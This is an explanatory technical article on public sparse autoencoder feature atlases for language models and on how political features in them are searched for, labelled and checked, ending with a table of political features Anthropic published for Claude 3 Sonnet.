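# Political features in public sparse autoencoder atlases of language models

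## What is a feature atlas, and which ones are public?

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The text passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token. Those numbers encode, for example, that "party" in a given sentence means a political party and not a birthday party, but nobody assigned the numbers their meanings, so this information can't be read off directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a small number of active features. A feature is one direction in the model's internal activity, with a value for how strongly it is present at each token. The full set of features an SAE has learned is its dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary's width.

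A feature atlas is a published dictionary, or family of dictionaries, with a page for each feature. The page usually shows passages on which the feature fires (its value there is above zero) and a short description of what those passages share. Since 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire and a group at Fudan University have released dictionaries in which people can look for features related to politicians, parties, ideologies and contested issues. These dictionaries let people study how a model handles politics through its internal activity as well as its answers. A subject feature fires on a topic such as abortion whoever is speaking, while a stance feature fires on one side's position on that topic. The two can look alike on a page of excerpts.

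### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single computing unit whose output is one number. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) calls such neurons polysemantic. If one neuron fired for elections and another for taxes, researchers could inspect the neurons directly and would not need a dictionary.

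*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, sets out the usual explanation, which has two parts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its activity. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for a vast number that are almost at right angles. The concepts then interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference is tolerable as long as few of them are present at once. A single neuron's activity mixes small contributions from many directions, so its behaviour looks jumbled.

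Templeton and colleagues checked whether their features simply duplicated individual neurons. They took a random subset of features from their smallest dictionary and measured each one's correlation with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict their activity on text it had not seen. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. These results are good evidence that sparse autoencoders find something individual neurons do not offer, but weaker evidence that the model itself computes with these features. The same team is "pretty persuaded" that features and superposition are a useful theory, but concedes that the theory has had little testing. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu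 and colleagues (2024) also mention published counterexamples and keep the hypothesis as a framework.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first choose where in the model to record activity. For most of the dictionaries relevant here, this is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Researchers then run a large body of text through the model, store the vector at each token, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a few active features.

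The formulas below are those of Templeton and colleagues, with shorter symbols. Let **x** be the activity at one token, a vector of *D* numbers, and let the dictionary have *F* features, with *F* much larger than *D*. The encoder computes a value for each feature *i*:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i\right)$$

Here **e** stands for the encoder weights of feature *i*, a list of *D* numbers that the formula multiplies with **x** term by term and sums; *a* is a constant, called a bias. ReLU leaves positive results alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so every feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then adds up the directions **d** of the active features, each in proportion to its value, together with a bias **c** of its own, to give a reconstruction:

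$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of}\left[\, \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\| \right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty to almost zero by making the feature values tiny and the directions long.

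To see what each piece does, suppose the model's activity is only two numbers per token, and the dictionary has three features, for elections, taxation and football. Their decoder directions are (1, 0) for elections, (−0.5, 0.866) for taxation and (−0.5, −0.866) for football, which all have length 1 and are evenly spaced around the plane. The encoder uses the same directions, every bias is zero, and λ = 0.1. The first of the two numbers changes for all three subjects, so a reader would learn little from it alone. Single neurons are hard to interpret for the same reason.

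A token that concerns only elections has activity (2, 0). The encoder's products are 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into feature values of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which matches the original exactly, so the error is zero and the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The values 3, 1 and 1 would also rebuild (2, 0), because the three directions sum to zero, but their loss would be 0.5. Without the penalty, both sets of values would have zero loss, so the loss would not favour the one with a single active feature.

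The penalty also makes feature values slightly too low. If the elections feature had a value of 1.95 instead of 2, the error would rise by 0.0025 but the penalty would fall by 0.005, so training favors the lower value. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it significantly harms their dictionaries.

A token from a passage about tax policy in an election campaign might combine two parts elections and one part taxation, giving it the activity (1.5, 0.866). The encoder's products are 1.5 for elections, 0 for taxation and −1.5 for football. The taxation feature therefore stays off even though the subject is present, and the reconstruction (1.5, 0) has a squared error of 0.75. A real dictionary has far more room than this plane with three features, but interference of this kind is one reason why an inactive feature doesn't prove that the model failed to register the topic.

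In the Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, out of as many as 33.5 million. The reconstructions account for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to 35% is left unexplained. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves the largest, labeled "34M", with about 12 million live features.

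Some of the extra features in a wider dictionary represent finer distinctions. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude dictionary becomes two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a tendency known as feature splitting. An entry for "conservatives" in a narrow dictionary might be split into several narrower ones in a wide dictionary. Width also limits which rarer concepts get an entry at all.

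Other groups train their autoencoders differently, which affects when a feature counts as active. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) replaces ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. In Llama Scope, He and colleagues keep only the *K* strongest features at each token during training. They then replace that rule with a threshold, so that one feature's strength no longer affects whether another is active.

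### How an entry is made

A newly trained dictionary is only a set of numbered directions. To make an entry, its publisher runs a reference corpus through the model and the encoder, records every feature's value at every token, and keeps the passages with the highest values, called the feature's top activations. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues show excerpts from the twenty inputs that activate a feature most strongly, along with random samples from bands of weaker activity. They took these passages from The Pile (without its "books3" portion) and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, rather than from the text used to train the dictionaries. This corpus contains none of the chat transcripts used to fine-tune Claude, so a feature that matters mainly in conversation may look vague or odd in its excerpts.

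The weaker activation bands can show what else a feature responds to. The best-known entry in the Claude atlas, 34M/31164353, fires most strongly on passages that name the Golden Gate Bridge, and on essentially nothing else at that strength. At lower strengths, it also fires on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. A political feature that seems specific to one senator at its strongest activations could also fire more weakly on colleagues and rivals, and the top activations alone would not reveal this.

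Each feature then gets a label, a short description usually written by another language model. Hussein and colleagues describe the common method, which is to collect examples on which a feature fires and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire describes giving Claude examples from across the range of activation strengths, each typically consisting of the token on which the feature fired and the text before it. Goodfire then scored the labels by testing whether each was enough to distinguish a passage that activated the feature from one that did not. A stricter test used the ten most similar labels and required a model to pick one true example out of four. A label is still a guess based on excerpts and can be wrong.

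Two further items are calculated, without an interpreter. A model's last step turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Applying that step to a feature's direction alone gives the feature's promoted tokens, the ones whose probability the direction raises most. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts most of the public atlases, lists them as "positive logits". They can differ from the top activations, since a feature that fires after the word "Senator" might promote surnames. The other item is the activation density, the share of tokens in the reference corpus on which the feature fires. Lieberum and colleagues measured it over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 20 million tokens. A density of 0.01% in that sample means roughly 2,000 firings, which is plausible for a specific concept, whereas a feature that fires on a fifth of all tokens is unlikely to be about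 any politician. In their wider dictionaries most features fire less often than in the narrow ones, though a cluster of very frequent features persists.

Anthropic identifies each entry by the dictionary's approximate width and the feature's index, as in 34M/31164353. Neuronpedia uses the model, the layer and dictionary, and the index. The layer and dictionary part "50-resid-post-gf", for example, refers to Goodfire's residual-stream dictionary for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. An index has meaning only within its own dictionary, so feature 500 at layer 12 has no connection to feature 500 at layer 20 by virtue of the shared number.

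### The public atlases

On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Templeton and colleagues studied a single layer halfway through the fine-tuned version, where they expected to find abstract features. Claude is proprietary, so outsiders can read the published entries but cannot test how the features respond to new text.

Google's releases are open in that respect. Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 for Gemma 2, its family of open models. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor for Gemma 3 on 19 December 2025, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe it in detail in *Gemma Scope 2*. The successor covers five model sizes and provides a chat-tuned counterpart for every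 base-model dictionary. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the accompanying Google DeepMind post, mentions that the team has "deprioritized" fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, so the largest open collection comes from a group that now focuses on other work.

The two main sources of dictionaries for Meta's Llama models are Goodfire and Llama Scope, an academic project. Goodfire released a preview for Llama 3 8B in September 2024 and dictionaries for two later models in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Before the first preview, it filtered out a significant portion of the features it judged harmful, so an extremist or hateful theme could be missing from that interface because of the filtering. Llama Scope, released in October 2024, has 256 dictionaries, covering 32 layers with four reading points in each and two widths at each point.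 Older dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, are still in circulation. The page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* gives "gpt2-small-res-jb" as an example of a release that the software library SAELens can load.

The table gives widths for the residual stream, in thousands (K) or millions (M) of features. A dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

| Atlas | Model | Base or chat-tuned | Layers | Width | Training text | Who wrote the labels | Open to browsing in late 2026? |
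|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Chat-tuned | One, in the middle | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 | Text similar to parts of Claude's pretraining data, no chat transcripts | Mostly Claude, some by hand | Paper and its feature lists online; interactive browser – |
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Base | All 26 | 16K and 65K; up to 1M at selected layers | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | Language models, via Neuronpedia | Yes |
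| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | Base; chat-tuned at layers 9, 20, 31 | All 42 (base) | 16K and 131K; up to 1M at selected base layers | As above; chat-tuned version adds chat formatting | Language models, via Neuronpedia | Yes |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | Base | 10, 22, 34 | 131K | As above | Language models, via Neuronpedia | Yes |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Both | All | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers per model | Gemma 3's pretraining distribution; chat prompts with Gemma's replies for the chat-tuned models | – | Yes |
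| Goodfire, September 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Chat-tuned | 19 | – | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations | Claude | Demo deprecated |
| Goodfire, January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 19 | – | – | – | Weights released on Hugging Face; pages – |
| Goodfire, January 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | Chat-tuned | 50 | – | – | Automatic labels on Neuronpedia | Yes |
| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | All 32 | 32K and 128K | SlimPajama, a mix of web text, code, books and papers | – | Weights and viewing tools released; pages – |
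| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | Base | – | – | – | – | Loadable through SAELens; pages – |

The list is not exhaustive. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several open suites and adds one for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A Neuronpedia newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, announced entries for an open OpenAI model and for seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Llama 3.1 entries came from a project on misaligned personas.

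The columns for tuning and training text matter when comparing entries across atlases. A base model has only learned to continue text, whereas a chat-tuned model has been trained further to answer users, so a dictionary for the first may describe the second poorly. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by inserting reconstructions from base-model dictionaries into the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The model's predictions became only slightly worse, almost matching the results with dictionaries trained on the chat-tuned model itself. Goodfire, however, found that dictionaries trained on a non-chat model or on web text transferred less well to chat applications, and suspected that many influential features activate on special tokens that occur only in chats. The two findings are compatible. Most features appear to carry over, but those that govern how a model replies, possibly including how it declines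 to take sides, are the most likely to be missing from a base-model atlas.

Lieberum and colleagues also tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries on different kinds of text, and performance was worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They attribute this to the predominantly English training text, so the problem is probably the language rather than the parliamentary subject matter. Either cause would make it harder to find features for German or Polish party politics in Gemma Scope.

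In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its original research page stating that its SAE demo interface and API "have been deprecated". Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page still lists Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary and lets users search labels and browse features. Google's *Gemma Scope* page describes the original Gemma 2 release as still available, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page lets users browse and search the features of that release's successor.

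The labels on these pages can change while the features stay the same. According to its newsletter, Neuronpedia has rewritten many of the Gemma Scope labels using a new prompt designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rewritten labels are at five later layers of Gemma 2 2B, five of the base 9B model and three of its chat-tuned version. Someone who looks up a feature cited in a 2024 paper may therefore find the same excerpts under a different description, so it is safer to cite a feature by its identifier than by its label.

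Neuronpedia now also offers more than feature pages. Its 2026 menu prominently lists Circuit Tracer, which maps how features affect one another across layers, along with the Assistant Axis, Natural Language Autoencoders and the Jacobian Lens. The Llama 3.3 70B page includes HeadVis, a viewer for the model's attention heads.

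## How is a political feature found, and how far can its label be trusted?

Even the smaller public dictionaries have tens of thousands of entries, too many to read one by one, so anyone looking for political features has to search for them. Every search method misses some of them. A feature's label is the quickest guide to what it does, but a plausible label can mislead in several ways.

### Searching a dictionary

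The simplest method is to search the labels for a keyword such as "Republican" or "abortion". The search matches only the words that a labelling model chose. For example, Neuronpedia lists two labels for feature 1913 at layer 3 of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "political terms related to the two major parties in the US - Democrats and Republicans", and GPT-4o mini described it as "references to political party affiliations and voting behavior". Searches for "Democrats" and "voting" each match only one of these labels. The tokens that the feature promotes most are "senators", "lawmakers", "Legislature" and "legislators", which suggest a feature about legislatures. Neither label mentions legislatures, so a search for "Senate" would miss the feature.

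A researcher can search for features without relying on their labels by giving the model a phrase such as "The senator voted", picking a token and listing the features most active there. Templeton and colleagues relied mainly on prompts of this kind for Claude 3 Sonnet. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest feature was the one for that bridge, but the next four included one for the word "bridge" in several languages (34M/17589304) and one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges (34M/21213725). A list for "voted" might similarly begin with features for the word itself or for past-tense verbs, and specifically political features might appear further down.

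To filter out irrelevant features, Templeton and colleagues often kept only those that were active on every prompt in a set and silent on a set of contrasting prompts. Which features remain depends on the contrast. Comparing sentences about senators with recipes will leave features for politics in general. To find a feature for support of gun control, the contrasting sentences have to oppose gun control in otherwise similar words, or the filter will return features about guns. The filter also discards a good feature that misses one prompt, and it lets some irrelevant features through by chance. If one irrelevant feature in a thousand passed a small set of prompts, a dictionary of 24,576 features would still return about 25 of them.

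One political feature can lead to others through its nearest neighbours. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions **d** of two features:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two features is 1 when their directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist regions abroad were further still. Near a senator's feature, the same search might find features for the senator's colleagues, then for other legislatures. But the search has to start from a known feature, so it can miss a political feature that is far from every known one. An evaluation note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also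 reports that a dictionary contains clusters of closely related features that seem to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts. Two neighbours that both look like "Republican Party" may divide the mentions of the party between them, and a reader can't tell how from their similarity alone.

All these methods can also overlook features that are weak but important. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Features for the Los Angeles Lakers (1M/447200) and California (1M/81163) were among the five whose removal most affected the choice of "Sacramento" over "Albany". By strength of activation they ranked only 70th and 97th. The researchers therefore also searched by attribution, which estimates each feature's contribution to the gap between two possible next tokens:

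$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here *f* is the feature's value, and **g** is the gradient, which measures how the gap changes as the model's activity shifts slightly. In the basketball example, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten whose removal had the largest effect, compared with three of the ten most active features. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked. For politics, the two tokens could be "Republican" and "Democrat" after a description of a voter. The result would apply only to that choice in that sentence, and only to the layer on which the dictionary was trained.

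A failed search is weak evidence that a feature is missing. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, took 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest Claude dictionary, looked for counterparts in the list for the largest, and found seven. The fifteen without a match included the features for criticism of Democrats (1M/461441) and of Republicans (1M/77390). The post's author took this as a sign that sparse autoencoders don't find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that the published lists were not exhaustive, and bet at 80% confidence that a search of the full 34M browser would find at least some of the missing features. The reply is convincing for this tally, since nobody had searched the larger dictionary itself.

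### Three pages from GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a weak model by current standards, but its dictionaries have simple pages. These three features all appear to be about parties or ideology:

| Feature | One of its labels, shortened | Leading promoted tokens, with scores | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, feature 9907 | Interactions between Republicans and Democrats | "Republicans" 2.02, "Democrats" 2.00, "GOP" 1.83, "Dems" 1.74 | 0.662% |
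| Layer 0, feature 7858 | The word "Democrat" | "Democrat" 3.68, "Democrats" 2.42, "Democratic" 2.38, "Republican" 2.18 | 0.010% |
| Layer 7, feature 1305 | Left-wing political affiliations | "hander" 0.87, "wing" 0.77, "thirds" 0.75, "flank" 0.69 | 0.056% |

Neuronpedia has a second label for the layer 10 feature, which mentions "tensions between Republicans and Democrats". Both labels fit the promoted tokens. The scores of the two party names differ by only 0.02. Scores are logarithmic, so at a feature strength of 1 that gap would multiply the odds between the two words by *e* to the power 0.02, a change of about 2%, ignoring later layers and the rescaling before the model's last step. The direction raises both party names almost equally, so it would be wrong to call this a Republican feature just because "Republicans" comes first.

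However, the balance between the promoted party names doesn't show when the feature fires. A feature could fire only on speeches by Republicans and still promote both names, because such speeches often mention both parties. The promoted tokens also don't support the words "interactions" and "tensions" in the label, since a plain list of election results would include both parties' names too. The pages for the other dictionaries give a reference corpus of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the layer 10 page uses the same corpus, the feature's density means it fired about 20,800 times, or once in every 151 tokens. That seems too often for a feature that fires only on conflict between the parties, and fits one that stays active through much of an ordinary political article.

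The page also lists the tokens whose probability the direction lowers most. They include the British spellings "metre", "catalogue" and "analyse", but these may be a coincidence, and without a further test they don't show that the feature marks American text. The list also contains "sterdam" and "obyl", apparently the ends of "Amsterdam" and "Chernobyl", and its largest score is only −0.95.

The layer 0 feature promotes "Democrat" much more strongly than "Republican". By the same arithmetic, the gap of 1.50 would change the odds by a factor of about 4.5. The feature is close to a detector for a word, because Neuronpedia places it in the residual stream before the model's first layer, where the model has only the token and its position. It therefore cannot distinguish praise of a Democrat from an attack on one, so the gap doesn't justify calling it a feature for one side. With a density of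 0.010%, it fired only about 300 times in the whole corpus. "Republican" probably appears among the promoted tokens because the model stores similar vectors for words that people use in similar contexts.

Neuronpedia's two labels for feature 1305 at layer 7 both describe left-wing politics, which is probably too narrow. Most of the promoted tokens are continuations of the word "left", as in "left-hander", "left wing", "left flank", "left-leaning" and "left brain". If "left-wing" was the most common such phrase among the strongest examples, a labelling model could easily have mislabelled a feature that responds to the word "left" as one about ideology. The promoted tokens don't settle whether the feature is political, because their scores are low and a political feature might also promote "wing" and "leaning". A better test would be to run the feature on a sentence about a left-handed pitcher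 and on one about a socialist party that doesn't contain the word "left". The label would be wrong if the feature fired on the first and not the second.

The model and layer also affect how well promoted tokens support an interpretation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tested whether a feature's ten most promoted tokens resembled one another in spelling and in the model's own vectors, and whether the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features passed on average, and more passed in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the first layers and over half did in the last. A political feature from an early Llama layer may therefore promote nonsense and still respond to a clear concept. These shares depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and the spelling test would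 count against a list that mixes "Republicans" with "Democrats". For the features that passed, the tokens did predict an effect. In 88% to 100% of pairs, setting such a feature to zero changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did.

### Strong and weak activations

Models that label features usually work from a feature's strongest examples, but most activations are much weaker. Templeton and colleagues tested how well a description holds at different strengths, a property they call specificity. They took about 1,000 activations for each of four features and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the proposed description. Text with the strongest activations matched closely, and the match worsened as activation weakened. They had chosen these features because they were easy to interpret, so descriptions of randomly chosen features could fit less well.

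Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a feature fires more strongly on some examples than on others. Strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The autoencoder might also separate features imperfectly, or the feature's description might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strength. If a feature for one politician fires weakly on text about rivals, the cause could be a meaningful association or just interference between directions.

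*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming features after their top examples gives "a false sense of security". The post notes that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the text at a typical activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Its author estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that the name fits less than 10% of activations. Anthropic's feature pages can hide this because they sample from evenly spaced bands of activation strength and give each band equal space, even if the top bands contain a tiny share of the activations.

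In a comment below the post, another researcher suggested weighting each activation by its strength, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Suppose a feature for a senator fires 1,000 times: 100 times at strength 20 on passages about her, and 900 times at strength 1 on other things. Her name fits 10% of the activations but 69% of their total strength (2,000 of 2,900). Templeton and colleagues similarly say that the largest activations have the most influence on behaviour.

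The reply works for someone who wants to know what a feature does when it is strongly active, or who plans to turn it up, but the critique applies to anyone who counts how often a feature fires. Most firings of a "Democratic Party" feature in a model's answers would be weak, and the label may not fit those. Counting only activations above a minimum strength would remove many of them, but it would also remove some real mentions of the party. The commenter conceded that weak activations matter too, because other computations in the model may use them.

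They also contain more information than the critique suggests. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran an experiment that needed no labels, with themselves as the test subjects. They looked at five short texts at a time. A feature fired at similar strength on four of them and not at all on the fifth, and they had to pick the odd one out. They were right 65% of the time over 56 features, and 78% on the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell at lower strengths but stayed well above chance. The features came from a very small model, SmolLM2 135M, so the figures may not carry over to larger models.

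### When a feature stays silent

Sensitivity is how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its label. It differs from specificity, which concerns only the times when the feature fires. A feature labelled "immigration" might fire only on passages about immigration and still miss half of them. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. They made only a basic check, in which the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the start of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) returned to the problem with a method that filters an existing dataset for matching passages. A feature may fail such a test because the description used to choose the passages is inaccurate.

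Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their descriptions. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a feature fired, asked for ten new ones like them, and counted how many made the feature fire. They applied this test to the dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that the new passages were suitable, rating 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

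Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not fire because a more specific one fires instead. A feature for "politicians" might not fire on a sentence about Margaret Thatcher if the dictionary has a separate feature for her. Tian and colleagues also excluded any feature for which they could not collect 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that often failed to fire on shortened versions of its own examples. Together these rules removed 79% of features from the largest dictionaries. A feature for an obscure minister would probably have been among them, so the results provide little evidence about such features.

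When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the request for new passages in early trials, the passages became less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general. A label such as "political references" would lead to passages about parliaments and treaties, when the feature may respond only to American parties.

### Scoring a label

Since nobody can check millions of labels by hand, researchers use language models to score them. In one common test, fuzzing, they give the scoring model a label and a short passage with some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

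Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small at layer 8. In 91.3% of the passages where the feature fired, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had cropped the text around it. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. When Chen placed some marks at random instead, the rule scored 0.880, and its advantage over the language models was no longer statistically significant.

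Chen found no sign that the scoring models had used this shortcut, although few passages could have revealed it. Because a high fuzzing score is possible without a good label, the score means little unless it beats the score from such a rule. Chen also tested the labels on naturally occurring text, using a commercial decision model called Jev to predict the activation of 49 features token by token. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. This suggests that the labels carry information about a feature's activity but leave most of its variation unexplained.

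In *DECODE* (2026), three experts sorted features from a dictionary of 16,384 into five diagnostic categories and caught failures of the autoencoder itself that the automatic baseline had accepted as valid. On a reference set of 233 features, their manual labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance over the categories. Labels that an automatic method had extended from the experts' work scored between 0.23 and 0.29. Some researchers already treat public labels with caution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, uses Neuronpedia's descriptions "only as a cross-check rather than as ground truth".

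### Telling real features from spurious ones

A label can also accurately describe a feature that tells us little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones, while accounting for 71% of the variance. The team then trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones.

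The second result is less damaging to the atlases than it sounds. The closest match came from dictionaries that kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A unit direction at that limit still has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to where it began (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so training could still adjust it considerably. However, a well-scored label is not enough to show that a political feature is a unit the model itself uses. Showing that requires intervening on the feature, and labels don't always predict the effects of steering.

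Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes a statistical filter for the lucky matches that any large search produces. The method creates a "knockoff" for each feature, an artificial copy with the same pattern of correlations but no connection to the property under study. A classifier then has access to both, and each feature receives the score

$$W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde{\beta}_i|$$

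where β is the weight the classifier gives the feature and β̃ the weight it gives the copy. A large positive score means that the feature helps more than its copy. The cutoff is set so that, on average, no more than 10% of the chosen features should be false discoveries. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small research model, on film reviews marked positive or negative, and 129 passed.

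Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% represent "noise or spurious correlations". The filter tests only whether a feature helps to predict one chosen property. A good feature for senators would fail because senators have little to do with whether a reviewer liked a film. With speeches marked by the speaker's party instead of film reviews, the filter could reduce the number of chance matches in a search for partisan features, though a feature could still pass by tracking the topics each party prefers to discuss.

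## Which political features has Anthropic published for Claude?

Anthropic named political features of Claude 3 Sonnet in two publications in 2024. The May paper by Templeton and colleagues prints excerpts for some features and only a label for others. Its appendix lists 90 features that the team considered potentially relevant to safety research, three of them under the heading "Politics". Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published in October, covers 29 features chosen for a study of social bias and political opinion. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives their identifiers and full labels.

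The table groups the main entries by subject. Anthropic lists some of them under less obvious headings, with democracy under "Bias and misinformation" and political revolution under "Power-seeking behavior". Durmus gives the October identifiers without naming an autoencoder. The table adds the 34M prefix to them because Anthropic attributes the results to its 34M autoencoder and five of the 29 numbers match 34M entries in the May paper.

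| Subject | Identifier | Label, shortened | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 4M/2123312 | Margaret Thatcher | May |
| | 4M/2060539 | Abraham Lincoln | May |
| | 34M/3542651 | Support for Donald Trump and his MAGA movement | May |
| Parties | 1M/461441 | Criticism of left-wing politics / Democrats | May |
| | 1M/77390 | Criticism of right-wing politics / Republicans | May |
| Ideologies and neutrality | 34M/27089503 | Mentions of left-wing, progressive or liberal politics | October |
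| | 34M/23172036 | Republicanism, republicanism concepts | October |
| | 34M/15901862 | Republicanism, republican thought and ideas | October |
| | 34M/31619155 | American exceptionalism | May |
| | 34M/18968591 | Non-partisanship, political neutrality, independence | October |
| | 34M/15597496 | Political neutrality, non-partisanship | October |
| Elections and government | 34M/1268180 | Truth, facts, democracy and defending democratic institutions | May |
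| | 1M/380154 | Political revolution | May |
| Contested issues | 34M/25929790 | Pro-life, anti-abortion | October |
| | 34M/24676708 | Immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers | October |
| | 34M/13027110 | Misinformation, conspiracy theories, opposition to COVID-19 vaccines and mandates | May |
| | 34M/3104705 | Whether women should hold power in government or leadership | May |
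| | 34M/1614120 | Gender roles, especially attitudes to working mothers | May and October |
| | 34M/13890342 | Racist claims about crime | May |
| | 34M/30611751 | Muslims and Islam associated with terrorism | May |

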